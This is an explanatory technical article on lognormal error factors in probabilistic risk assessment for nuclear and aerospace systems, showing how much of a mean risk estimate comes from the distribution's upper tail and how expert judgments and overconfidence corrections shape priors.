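# Lognormal error factors and risk estimates set by the upper tail

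## What an error factor is and why risk assessors use it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), estimates how often accidents happen by modelling the combinations of failures that cause them. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power plants, where serious accidents happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Most inputs to a PRA model are uncertain by a factor of several or more. Analysts commonly describe that uncertainty with a lognormal distribution and give its width as a single number called the error factor.

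Suppose an engineer judges that an accident has a frequency of "about 1 in 1,000 per year, give or take a factor of 10". An analyst would usually read this as a median of 0.001 per year and an error factor of 10. The lognormal distribution with those values has a mean of 0.0027 per year, nearly three times the engineer's figure, because its long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. The difference matters because regulators generally compare the mean with their safety limits.

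### Basic terms

A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), an audit report by the Office of the Inspector General of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of 100 reactors running for 10 years, which makes 1,000 reactor-years. If each has a core damage frequency of 0.001 per reactor-year, one core damage event should be expected in that decade. Unlike a probability, a frequency can exceed 1. If events arrive at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in a time T is 1 − exp(−frequency × T). At 0.001 per year, the one-year probability is 0.0009995, nearly the same as the frequency. At 2 per year, it is 0.86.

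Analysts describe an uncertain frequency with a probability distribution over its possible values. The true value has a 95% chance of lying below the distribution's 95th percentile and an even chance of lying below its median. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. A few high values can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. For example, if nine of ten equally likely values are 0.001 and the tenth is 0.1, the median is 0.001 but the mean is 0.0109.

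The prior distribution, or prior, represents the analyst's belief about a frequency before accounting for the observed data, and the posterior represents that belief afterwards. To calculate the posterior with Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the prior weight of each possible frequency by the chance of seeing the observed number of events if that frequency were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

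A fault tree is a diagram that shows how basic failures can lead to the accident of interest, called the top event. If cooling stops only when both pumps fail, an AND gate joins the pump failures, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. If either a burst pipe or a stuck valve would stop cooling, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst can add their probabilities if these are small.

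### The lognormal distribution and its conversions

A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its natural logarithm has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The logarithm's mean, mu, and standard deviation, sigma, determine the curve. Because the curve is symmetric, mu is also the median of the logarithm, so the median of the quantity is exp(mu). The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, as the Idaho National Laboratory shows, so the 95th percentile of the quantity is exp(mu + 1.645 sigma).

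The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals exp(1.645 sigma) for a lognormal. Because the bell curve of the logarithm is symmetric, the 5th percentile is the median divided by the error factor. The 95th percentile is therefore the 5th multiplied by the error factor squared. With an error factor of 10, the two differ by a factor of 100, as in the engineer's 90% range of 0.0001 to 0.01 per year. The smallest possible error factor is 1, which represents certainty.

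Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a paper written for aerospace analysts at NASA and elsewhere, point out that any two of these values determine all the rest. The conversions, with the engineer's case worked out, are:

| Quantity | Formula | Median 0.001 per year, EF 10 |
|---|---|---|
| mu | ln(median) | −6.91 |
| sigma | ln(EF) / 1.645 | 1.40 |
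| 5th percentile | median / EF | 0.0001 |
| 95th percentile | median × EF | 0.01 |
| Mean | median × exp(sigma² / 2) | 0.0027 |
| Mode (the peak of the curve) | median × exp(−sigma²) | 0.00014 |
| Standard deviation | mean × √(exp(sigma²) − 1) | 0.0066 |
| Median, from a 90% range | √(5th percentile × 95th percentile) | 0.001 |
| EF, from a 90% range | √(95th percentile / 5th percentile) | 10 |

The formula for the mean is surprising because it puts the mean above the median. A frequency 10 times the median and a frequency one-tenth of the median are equally far from it on a logarithmic scale, but their average is 5.05 times the median. The same effect holds for the whole distribution. The quantity equals the median times exp(sigma × Z), where Z is a standard normal variable, so its mean is the median times the mean of exp(sigma × Z). The mean of exp(sigma × Z) is an integral over the bell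 curve, and completing the square in the exponent turns it into exp(sigma² / 2) times the area under a bell curve centred at sigma. That area is 1, so the mean of the quantity is the median times exp(sigma² / 2).

The ratio of mean to median rises quickly with the error factor because it depends on the square of sigma. The mean is 1.25 times the median at an error factor of 3, 2.7 times at 10 and 8.5 times at 30, and a growing share of the mean comes from values above the 95th percentile. Britton and colleagues work through a component with a median of 50 failures per million hours and an error factor of 9. Its mean is 122 and its mode about 8, so three figures that could each be taken as the "typical" rate differ by a factor of more than 14. In their experience, the engineers who supply such judgments know the normal distribution well, where all three are equal, but have little direct experience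 with skewed ones.

### Origin in the Reactor Safety Study

The practice goes back to the first attempt to quantify the risk of the whole US reactor fleet. According to Nuclear News (2021), an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, met Norman Rasmussen in March 1972. Rasmussen was a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the Commission had recruited to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major accident. He proposed to build the estimate up from component failures, using fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. In a later guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) procedures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the study as the first major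 application of these techniques.

The error factors are in an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975). Rasmussen's team collected failure rates from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants, and found that the sources agreed with one another only to within one or two orders of magnitude. So the team did not look for a single best value for each component. For each one they plotted the values from the various sources, decided how much weight each deserved, and laid a range over about 90% of them. They took the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which fixes one lognormal distribution and no other. They also rounded every end point to the nearest half power of ten, so that all the figures begin with a 1 or a 3 (the 3 stands for the square root of 10, about 3.16). This is why the error factors in the appendix are 3, 10 and 30. Three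 entries show the pattern:

| Failure | 90% range | Median | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump does not start, per demand | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 3 |
| Pump stops running in normal conditions, per hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Section of large pipe ruptures or plugs, per hour | 3 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 |

Error factors tend to be larger when there is less evidence. The team could check its ranges against 303 safety-related failures, including pump and valve failures, that 17 nuclear plants had reported for 1972. For the rupture of a large coolant pipe, it had about 150 reactor-years of commercial operation with no ruptures. Assuming one failure gave an upper bound of 1/150, or 0.007 per plant-year, which the team said was high because data were scarce, not because pipes broke that often. To narrow the estimate, the team had to use data from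 naval reactors, conventional power stations and British pressure equipment, none of which closely matched a reactor's coolant piping. The appendix also gives an error factor of 30 for serious post-accident leaks from containment welds, flanges and gaskets.

The team wanted results for a population of 100 reactors, so each range covers real differences between plants as well as uncertainty about any one of them. They noted that an analyst could also treat the distributions as Bayesian priors, and most later users have read them that way. They aimed only for order-of-magnitude accuracy because they reasoned that a risk assessment can tolerate larger errors than a reliability calculation. At that level of accuracy, they reported, it made little difference whether a "90%" range really covered 85% or 95%. This is fair for a range of a factor of 10 either way. In the engineer's case, the mean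 would be 0.0036 with 85% coverage and 0.0020 with 95%. That difference does matter to a reader who wants the mean to better than a factor of two.

The wider method spread beyond Rasmussen's team through training. Starting in 1975, instructors taught a short course on system safety to more than 200 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and contractors, and the agency's handbook on fault trees grew out of that course.

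### Reasons for choosing the lognormal

The most basic reason to use a lognormal distribution is that it gives no probability to negative frequencies, which are impossible. A normal distribution centred on 0.001 per year, with its 95th percentile at 0.01, would have 43% of its probability below zero.

The lognormal distribution also matches how people talk about rare events. Someone who says "a factor of 10 either way" is describing a range that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and a bell curve on that scale is a lognormal. Britton and colleagues cite evidence that people perceive quantities in general on a roughly logarithmic scale.

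A more theoretical argument for the lognormal applies when a failure rate is the product of many independent influences, such as the quality of the part, the load on it, the temperature and the care of the maintenance crew. The logarithm of the rate is then a sum of many terms. By the central limit theorem, such sums tend towards a normal distribution, so the rate itself tends towards a lognormal. Software may be an example. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield start from earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of program faults follow a lognormal, and propose a model in which the structure of the program produces something close to that distribution.

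Rasmussen's team also used the lognormal for the duration of tests and repairs, partly for convenience, since they could derive everything they needed from the two ends of a range. Pump tests, for example, took from 15 minutes to 4 hours. The conversions above turn this range into a median of 1 hour, an error factor of 4 and a mean of 1.4 hours, which the team used as the time a pump was out of service. They also chose the lognormal because its skewed curve can represent jobs that mostly finish quickly but sometimes take much longer, and because it agreed well with repair times from four operating plants.

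These arguments support different conclusions. Positive values and order-of-magnitude judgments are reasons to use a logarithmic scale, but other curves on that scale would work as well. The argument from products favours the bell shape, though mainly near the middle, because the central limit theorem is a poor guide to the far tail when the number of factors is modest. The match with repair times is direct evidence, but only about events that happen every month. For failure rates, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in the same appendix that its lognormal curves would not necessarily fit the recorded data best, because they came from the team's assessment of the sources and not from curve fitting.

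The lognormal also has no upper limit, which is a well-known defect. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, note that this can make it a problematic choice for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The size of the problem depends on the median. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, less than a millionth of the distribution lies above 1. With a median of 0.1 and the same error factor, the 95th percentile is exactly 1, so 5% of the distribution lies above 1. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering the logistic-normal distribution in such cases. It places the bell curve on ln(p / (1 − p)) instead of ln(p), which keeps p between 0 and 1 and preserves a heavy upper tail. However, its mean has no simple formula, so the analyst has to compute it numerically. The objection to the lognormal is weaker for a frequency, which can exceed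 1 per year, but the curve still gives some weight to rates that no engineer would believe.

### Error factors in current practice

The lognormal remains the standard choice in nuclear work. Kasperek's conference paper *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* (July 2026) reports that most of the generic industry sources used in the safety assessment of Switzerland's Leibstadt nuclear power plant give lognormal distributions. Widely used tables of human error probabilities also give lognormals, which probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) software has to cut off at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

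In the field that developed the method, the engineer's "give or take a factor of 10" is already a wide distribution, and 30 is close to the limit of what analysts normally use. Kelly and colleagues describe a lognormal with an error factor of 10 as "quite diffuse", referring to components such as pumps, for which operators have decades of records. Kasperek calls error factors above 30 "very rare" in the Leibstadt assessment. To test a new way of updating priors, Kasperek generated synthetic cases with error factors of 2.5, 10 and 30, choosing the ranges to be realistic for the plant. These values are close to the 3, 10 and 30 used in 1975.

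## How much of the mean comes from the upper tail

The tail share is the fraction of the mean that comes from values above the 95th percentile. If an engineer gives a median of 0.001 per year and an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is 0.01 per year and the tail share is 40%. The engineer has judged only that frequencies above 0.01 per year are 5% likely, and the lognormal formula alone determines how high they go. The tail share rises to 66% at an error factor of 30 and 88% at 100.

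### Calculating the tail share

Dividing the engineer's distribution into bands shows where the mean comes from:

| Frequency per year | Probability | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 45% | 8% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 45% | 52% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 4.95% | 37% |
| Above 0.1 | 0.05% | 3% |

The bands just below and just above the median are equally likely, but the upper one contributes more than six times as much to the mean because its frequencies are higher. The band from 0.01 to 0.1 is only a ninth as likely as the band just below the median but contributes almost five times as much.

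An exact formula for the share follows from the same step that gave the mean, completing the square. If b(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, that step gives

exp(sigma × z) × b(z) = exp(sigma² / 2) × b(z − sigma)

The left side is the contribution to the mean at z, in units of the median. The right side is the standard normal curve shifted right by sigma and multiplied by exp(sigma² / 2), which is the ratio of the mean to the median.

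To find the share of the mean above percentile p, the analyst takes only the area of the moved curve to the right of z_p, the point on the standard normal curve with probability p below it. That area is

share of the mean above percentile p = Phi(sigma − z_p)

where Phi(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. For the 95th percentile, z_p is 1.645. With an error factor of 10, sigma is 1.40 and the tail share is Phi(−0.245), or 40%. The median does not appear in the formula. A pump that fails once in a thousand demands and a pipe that ruptures once in ten billion hours have the same tail share if they have the same error factor.

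Finkel (1990), in *A Simple Formula for Calculating the “Mass Density” of a Lognormally Distributed Characteristic*, derived such a formula for risk analysts to use on the back of an envelope. In Finkel's example, people's exposures to a toxic substance follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 2, and the most exposed 2.3% of people receive half of the total exposure. The formula above gives the same result, since 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than 2 standard deviations above its mean and Phi(2 − 2) is one half. The same arithmetic applies to a single uncertain frequency, with probability in place of people. However, an investigator can find the most exposed people and measure their exposure, while the top 5% of the distribution for a frequency represents an engineer's belief and can't be measured.

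The moved bell curve also shows which frequencies contribute most to the mean. Each equal step up a logarithmic scale from the median multiplies the frequency by the same factor but reduces the probability by a larger fraction than the step before. Near the median the probability falls only slightly, so the contribution grows. At sigma standard deviations above the median, the fall in probability exactly cancels the rise in frequency, and beyond that point the contributions shrink. On this scale the peak is therefore at the median times exp(sigma²), which in the engineer's case is 0.0071 per year, seven times the median. Half of the mean comes from frequencies above that point, which together have a probability of only 8%.

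### Error factors from 3 to 100

The table applies these formulas to four error factors. The mean lies sigma / 2 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so its percentile is Phi(sigma / 2).

| Error factor | Sigma | Mean / median | Percentile at which the mean lies | Tail share | Top slice of probability that contributes half of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63rd | 16% | 25% |
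| 10 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 76th | 40% | 8% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85th | 66% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 88% | 0.26% |

The tail above the 95th percentile contributes half of the mean when sigma is 1.645, which corresponds to an error factor of about 15. The mean reaches the 95th percentile when sigma is 3.29, or an error factor of about 224. Above that error factor, the analyst is more than 95% sure that the true frequency is lower than the mean.

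At an error factor of 10, the top 5% of values contribute 40% of the mean, so the tail only partly sets the mean. At an error factor of 30, they contribute two thirds. Error factors in nuclear practice usually range from 3 to 30. For a pump that fails to start, with an error factor of 3, the tail contributes little to the mean. For the rupture of a large pipe, with an error factor of 30, most of the mean comes from rates that the assessors thought very unlikely.

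If the error factor is 100 and the engineer's median stays at 0.001 per year, the mean is 0.05 per year, or one accident in 20 years. Contributions to the mean peak at 2.5 accidents per year, and half of the mean comes from higher frequencies. Few engineers who say "about 1 in 1,000 per year" would accept several accidents a year as a real possibility, and a few years without an accident would nearly rule out such a rate.

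The mean also becomes more sensitive to the error factor as the distribution widens. With the median fixed, doubling the error factor from 3 to 6 raises the mean by a factor of 1.4. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raises the mean by a factor of 2.0, from 30 to 60 by 2.6, and from 100 to 200 by 3.6. Changing "a factor of 30" to "a factor of 60" therefore affects the mean more than most revisions of the median would, though an expert unsure which to say may regard the choice as a detail.

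Something similar happened in a review of earthquake hazards at 69 nuclear plant sites in the eastern United States. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sent questionnaires to 11 experts on earthquake rates. For each region, the experts gave the intercept and slope of a line relating the logarithm of the earthquake rate to magnitude, with an uncertainty for each. A small error in the slope produces a large error in the rate at high magnitudes, so the answers implied very wide ranges for the rates of large earthquakes. In 1992 the laboratory interviewed the experts individually, gave them charts of the recorded earthquakes, and asked directly for a median and a range for the earthquake rate at two magnitudes.

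*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that the ranges narrowed considerably while the preferred values changed little. The new earthquake rates alone cut the mean frequency of shaking above 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) by a factor of 5. Narrowing a lognormal's error factor from 42 to 10, with the median unchanged, would have the same effect. The match with the formula is only rough. The laboratory also revised its models of how the ground moves, and the two changes together lowered the median hazard too and cut the mean by a factor of 5 to 30.

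Wide distributions also make the mean hard to calculate by simulation. PRA analysts commonly use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the result. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, calculated that a 90% confidence interval with a full width of 2% of the mean requires 16,500 draws for a lognormal with an error factor of 3 and about 170,000 for one with an error factor of 10. The number of draws is proportional to exp(sigma²) − 1, so it would be about 2 million at an error factor of 30 and 70 million at 100.

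The 95th percentile needs more draws than the mean at moderate error factors, but fewer when the distribution is wide enough. Deng concludes that the percentile needs more, which is true in the cases Deng worked out, where it needs about 54,000 draws at an error factor of 3 and 237,000 at 10. By the same formulas, the percentile needs about 520,000 draws at an error factor of 30, roughly a quarter as many as the mean. The order reverses because the precision of a percentile depends on how many draws land near it, while the mean depends on a few very large draws that most short runs miss. In a run of 100 draws at an error factor of 100, there is a 77% chance that none falls in the region that contributes half of the mean. The average of such a run will usually be much too low, with no sign of the error in the sample.

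### The same percentiles with different tails

Once an analyst has specified a curve, more computing power can fix a sampling error, but it cannot show whether the curve is right. To see how much the assumed curve matters, the analyst can keep the distribution the same up to the 95th percentile and change only the top 5%. The mean is then a constant contribution from the values up to the 95th percentile, plus 0.05 times the average of the values above it. With a median of 1 and an error factor of 10, the constant is 1.59 and the 95th percentile is 10.

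The mean is the lowest possible when every value above the 95th percentile is set equal to that percentile. Those values then average 10 and add 0.5 to the 1.59 contributed by the values below, which gives a mean of 2.1. With the lognormal tail, they average 21 and the mean is 2.7.

A power-law tail, also called a Pareto tail, is a common alternative. The probability of exceeding a value x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −a, where a is the index of the tail. A lower index means a heavier tail. The average of the values above any threshold is the threshold times a / (a − 1), as long as a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. An index of 1.5 puts the average at 3 times the 95th percentile, and an index of 1.1 puts it at 11 times. The table gives the resulting means, with the median always equal to 1:

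| Error factor | Higher values set to the 95th percentile | Lognormal tail | Pareto tail, index 1.5 | Pareto tail, index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 19 |
| 100 | 11 | 50 | 21 | 61 |

At an error factor of 10, three of the four means are within a factor of 1.5 of one another, so an analyst who wants only the order of magnitude could use any of the three. The fourth, from the Pareto tail with an index of 1.1, is 2.7 times the lognormal mean. At an error factor of 100, the means range from 11 to 61.

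The column with the lowest means also gives a stricter measure of dependence on the tail than the tail share does. Some of the tail share is unavoidable, because the top 5% of values must be at least as high as the 95th percentile. Only the rest depends on how far the curve extends beyond that percentile, and it makes up 22% of the lognormal mean at an error factor of 10, 49% at 30 and 78% at 100.

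The lognormal mean overtakes the mean for the Pareto tail with index 1.5 somewhere between error factors of 10 and 30. This happens because a wide lognormal falls more slowly just beyond the 95th percentile, although any power law eventually falls more slowly than any lognormal. At the 95th percentile, a lognormal with an error factor of 10 falls as steeply as a power law of index 1.47, so an index of 1.5 gives a similar mean. With an error factor of 100, the equivalent index is only 0.74, which is flatter than either Pareto tail. The lognormal steepens further out, but it does not reach an index of 1.5 until nearly 70,000 times the median, and only 12% of its mean comes from beyond that point. For very wide distributions, then, the lognormal is one of the heavier tails an analyst could choose, even though it has a finite mean and looks like a moderate choice.

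Tails with indices between 1.1 and 1.5 occur in real data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) fits power laws to 24 data sets from many fields. Its estimates correspond to an index of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks and 1.3 for the number of customers affected by US blackouts. (The printed exponents are higher by 1 because they describe the probability density, not the probability of exceeding a value.) For deaths in wars, as a proportion of the population of the countries involved, the index is 0.7, which would make the mean infinite if the power law continued forever. These data describe the sizes of events, not uncertainty about how often events happen. They make a heavy tail plausible in general, but give little guidance on which tail to use for a particular accident frequency.

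### A tail with an infinite mean

An analyst can match all three of the engineer's percentiles and still get an infinite mean by using a log-Student-t distribution, or log-t. A quantity has this distribution if its logarithm follows Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails. The degrees of freedom determine how heavy the tails are. With 10 degrees of freedom and a suitable width, the log-t has 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 0.1, 1 and 10, the same as a lognormal with a median of 1 and an error factor of 10. Its 99th percentile is 33 instead of 26, and its 99.9th is 193 instead of 76.

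The mean of the log-t is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom, even though these differences look modest. Far from the centre, the density of Student's t falls only as a power of the logarithm, while the quantity itself grows exponentially with the logarithm. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in density, so the contributions to the mean start to grow again and increase without limit.

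The log-t arises in ordinary statistical work. Major (2017), in *Bayesian Dragons*, an article for actuaries, points out that it results when an analyst estimates the two parameters of a lognormal from data using the usual reference priors, which are designed to add little information of their own. Because the analyst does not know sigma exactly, the prediction averages over lognormals with different sigmas. Very large sigmas are improbable, but the mean grows as exp(sigma² / 2), fast enough to outweigh their low probability.

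Major works through a case with 11 observations whose logarithms have a variance of 1. To get a finite mean, the analyst might ignore all values of sigma² above 15. This keeps about 99.95% of the probability, but the contributions to the mean only start to rise steeply there. Moving the cut-off from 15 to 20 adds less than 0.04% of the probability and roughly doubles the mean, so any finite mean calculated this way depends largely on the choice of cut-off.

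Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, found the same problem in real failure data. They reanalysed failure rates for digital control equipment that came from many sources and varied by orders of magnitude. To estimate how the rate varies from source to source, they had to assume a shape for that variation. They tried a lognormal with two different sets of limits on sigma, and a gamma distribution, which is also skewed and used for positive quantities but has a thinner upper tail.

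| Assumed curve | Median rate | 95th percentile | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.011 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Lognormal, sigma between 1 and 3.5 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Lognormal, sigma between 0 and 5 | 0.007 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The 95th percentile varies by less than a third, but the highest mean is 12 times the lowest and twice its own 95th percentile. Most of the difference between the two lognormal results comes from the upper limit on sigma. The mean is about 460 times the median at a sigma of 3.5 and about 270,000 times the median at a sigma of 5, so even a small probability of a sigma that large has a large effect on the mean.

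The earlier analysts of this equipment had chosen the narrower limits after looking at the data. Kelly and Atwood object that this excluded values of sigma that were still consistent with the data and made the mean too low. They also consider the gamma result too low, because a gamma curve can cover such a wide spread only by concentrating probability near zero. But they also call 1.1 unrepresentative.

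The choice of distribution made almost no difference to the mean in their other example, on losses of off-site power recorded by 23 sources. The rates varied much less in that example, with a 90% range equivalent to an error factor of about 3. The mean was 0.09 per year with a gamma distribution and 0.10 with a lognormal.

### Why data cannot settle the choice

For rare events, analysts cannot collect enough observations to show which tail is right. Suppose an analyst could measure the true accident frequency at each of 100 similar plants, and that these frequencies varied with an error factor of 10. About five plants would lie above the 95th percentile whichever tail was correct. The expected number of plants above 100 times the median would be 0.05 with the lognormal tail, 0.16 with the Pareto tail of index 1.5, and 0.4 with the Pareto tail of index 1.1. In all three cases the analyst would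 most likely find no plant above that level, although the means range from 2.7 to 7.1 times the median.

Real assessors have much less information than this. They can count events but cannot observe a frequency, and for serious accidents the count at most plants is zero. If the uncertainty concerns a single system rather than a group of similar ones, there is only one true frequency, so the analyst has no spread of values to compare with the curve.

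Even with plentiful observations, the tail of a lognormal is hard to tell from that of a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated artificial data from a lognormal with a sigma of 2, which is an error factor of 27, and typically could not reject a power law with 100 observations or fewer. Among 24 real data sets, they could rule out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of files downloaded from the web by people at a research laboratory. Citation counts for 415,229 scientific papers were compatible with both distributions, partly because only about 3,500 of the papers were in the tail used to fit the power law. They conclude that it is "extremely difficult" to distinguish the two without an extremely large data set.

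Clauset and colleagues argue that the choice between two curves that fit the data equally well matters when an analyst extends them far beyond the data, for example to predict the frequency of major earthquakes or meteor impacts. Curves that agree throughout the observed range can then give enormously different answers. The mean of a wide lognormal involves the same kind of extrapolation, even though it looks like a summary of the whole distribution.

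When the statistics are inconclusive, they recommend looking for a physical or theoretical reason to prefer one form. For an accident estimate, the most useful reason is often that the uncertain quantity has an upper limit. A probability, for example, cannot exceed 1, so its mean is finite whatever the shape of the curve.

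## Turning a judgment and a range into a prior

An expert usually gives the analyst a single number and some idea of how far off it could be. To turn these into a prior, the analyst has to decide what kind of average the number is, how far to widen the range for overconfidence, how to combine several experts, and what to do with values that cannot occur. When the error factor is large, any one of these decisions can change the mean by a factor of 10 or more.

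### Mean, median or mode

Reliability reports from contractors often give one failure rate per component without saying what kind of average it is. Britton and colleagues fit their example of 50 failures per million hours, with an error factor of 9, in three ways:

| What the analyst takes 50 to be | Mode | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 3.4 | 20 | 50 | 184 |
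| The median | 8.4 | 50 | 122 | 450 |
| The mode | 50 | 298 | 727 | 2,680 |

The highest mean is more than 14 times the lowest. With an error factor of 3, the three means are 50, 62 and 98, so the choice matters much less for a narrow distribution.

According to Britton and colleagues, aerospace analysts typically treat the number as a mean, often without a strong reason. They then choose an error factor by rule of thumb, using a larger one for data from less similar equipment. The ratio of mean to median grows with the error factor, so if the mean stays fixed, the median has to fall. Raising the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to 20 and the mode from 26 to 3.4. The analyst wanted to express less trust in the data, but under the new prior, the component is probably more reliable. Britton and colleagues call this non-conservative, meaning that it errs towards understating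 the risk.

If the mean is fixed, even the 95th percentile eventually falls as the error factor grows. It equals the mean times exp(1.645 sigma − sigma² / 2), which peaks at an error factor of about 15, so it never exceeds 3.9 times the mean. With a mean of 50, the 95th percentile is 120 at an error factor of 3, 193 at 15, and 99 at 100.

Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median instead, and describe the effect on risk as neutral. It is neutral in that half of the probability stays on each side of the expert's number, but the mean still rises with the error factor, from 62 to 122 in their example.

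They also show that the choice of whether to treat a judged failure rate as a mean, median or mode can reverse a decision. In their hypothetical case, a proven component with no backup has a mean of 50 failures per million hours. The alternative is a pair of redundant units that engineers judge to fail at rates of 150 and 200, with error factors of 6 and 9. A common cause can disable both units at once, and the fraction of failures that do so has a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.4. In a rough calculation, common causes account for most of the redundant pair's risk, at a little under a quarter of one unit's failure rate. That comes to about 35 per million hours if 150 is a mean, which is better than 50, but the average is about 64 if 150 is a median, which is worse.

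Fixing the mean is reasonable when the number comes from counting. If an industry database divides all recorded failures by all hours of operation, the result estimates the average rate across components, and the prior should have that average as its mean. Kelly and colleagues hold the mean fixed at 0.001 in their comparison of priors for a pump, and note that analysts often use such a mean to represent an industry average. Treating a well-supported average as a median, with an error factor of 9, would give the prior a mean 2.4 times the average that the data support. An expert's "about 50" does not come from such a calculation and is better read as a median.

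The simplest solution is to ask the expert for a median. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how the agency's staff did this with a panel of twelve specialists to estimate how often pipes and other parts of a reactor's cooling system break. Some panel members first calculated break frequencies for a few well-defined base cases, using operating records or models of crack growth. Each specialist then compared other parts of the plant with a base case. For each comparison, they gave a "mid value", with a 50% chance that the truth lay above it, and two bounds, each with a 5% chance that the truth lay beyond it.

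Many answers were lopsided, so the staff used a "split" lognormal, with one error factor above the median and another below. The upper error factor determines nearly all of the mean. Suppose an expert says that a frequency could be as high as 10 times the median or as low as one-thousandth of it. The split lognormal has a mean of 2.5 times the median. An analyst who ignores the median and fits a single lognormal to the two bounds gets an error factor of 100 and a mean of 5 times the expert's median, because the expert's doubt about how low the frequency could be now widens the upper tail too.

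### Allowing for overconfidence

People tend to make a 90% range too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that, especially for rare events, experts who try to give 5th and 95th percentiles are likely to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, a range that contains the truth only half the time.

To correct for this, the analyst keeps the median and assigns the expert's upper bound to a lower percentile, p. That bound is the median times exp(z_p × sigma), where z_p is again the standard normal point with probability p below it. Solving for sigma gives

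corrected error factor = (stated error factor)^(1.645 / z_p)

For the 75th percentile, z_p is 0.674 and the exponent is 2.44, so a stated error factor of 10 becomes 275. The engineer's median stays at 1 in 1,000 per year, but the mean rises by a factor of 127, from 0.0027 to 0.34 per year, or about one accident every three years.

The result is extremely sensitive to the assumed degree of overconfidence. The table shows the engineer's case for different values of the true coverage, which is how often ranges like this one contain the truth:

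| True coverage of the stated range | Percentile at its upper end | Corrected error factor | Mean, per year | Tail share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95th | 10 | 0.0027 | 40% |
| 80% | 90th | 19 | 0.0050 | 56% |
| 70% | 85th | 39 | 0.012 | 72% |
| 60% | 80th | 90 | 0.042 | 86% |
| 50% | 75th | 275 | 0.34 | 96% |
| 30% | 65th | 18,600 | 57,000 | over 99.9% |

The NRC cites earlier research in which nominal 90% ranges contained the truth only 30% to 70% of the time. Applying those rates to the engineer's range supports any mean from 0.012 to 57,000 accidents per year. The method produces an absurd upper figure because coverage measures how often the truth falls outside the stated range, but not how far outside. The lognormal formula sets that distance by stretching the whole curve.

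Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, compared 6,635 expert estimates with values that later became known. Of these, 529 concerned probabilities or frequencies, and the rest concerned physical quantities such as masses and times. For physical quantities, 90% of the true values lay between 0.165 and 9.8 times the estimate. For probabilities and frequencies, the 90% interval ran from 0.02 to 36 times the estimate, an error factor of 42. Using that error factor for the engineer's estimate, in place of any stated range, would give a mean of 0.013 per year.

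This measurement still leaves the tail uncertain. The middle 80% of the errors for probabilities ran from 0.08 to 7 times the estimate. A lognormal with that spread would have an error factor of about 18, not 42, so large errors were more common than a lognormal fitted to the smaller ones would predict. The 529 estimates also come from only 67 records in nine subject areas, and most of the events were not rare (the median true value was 0.1).

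For the rarest events in the data, with true probabilities near 1 in 100,000, Mosleh and Feldman put the chance of an error of a factor of 10 or more at nearly 60%. Estimates of these events were at least twice as likely to be too high by a factor of two as to be too low by the same factor. Some of this results from sorting by the true value, since events with very low true probabilities will include many that experts overestimated. But it is still a reason for caution about a correction that widens the upper tail and leaves the median unchanged.

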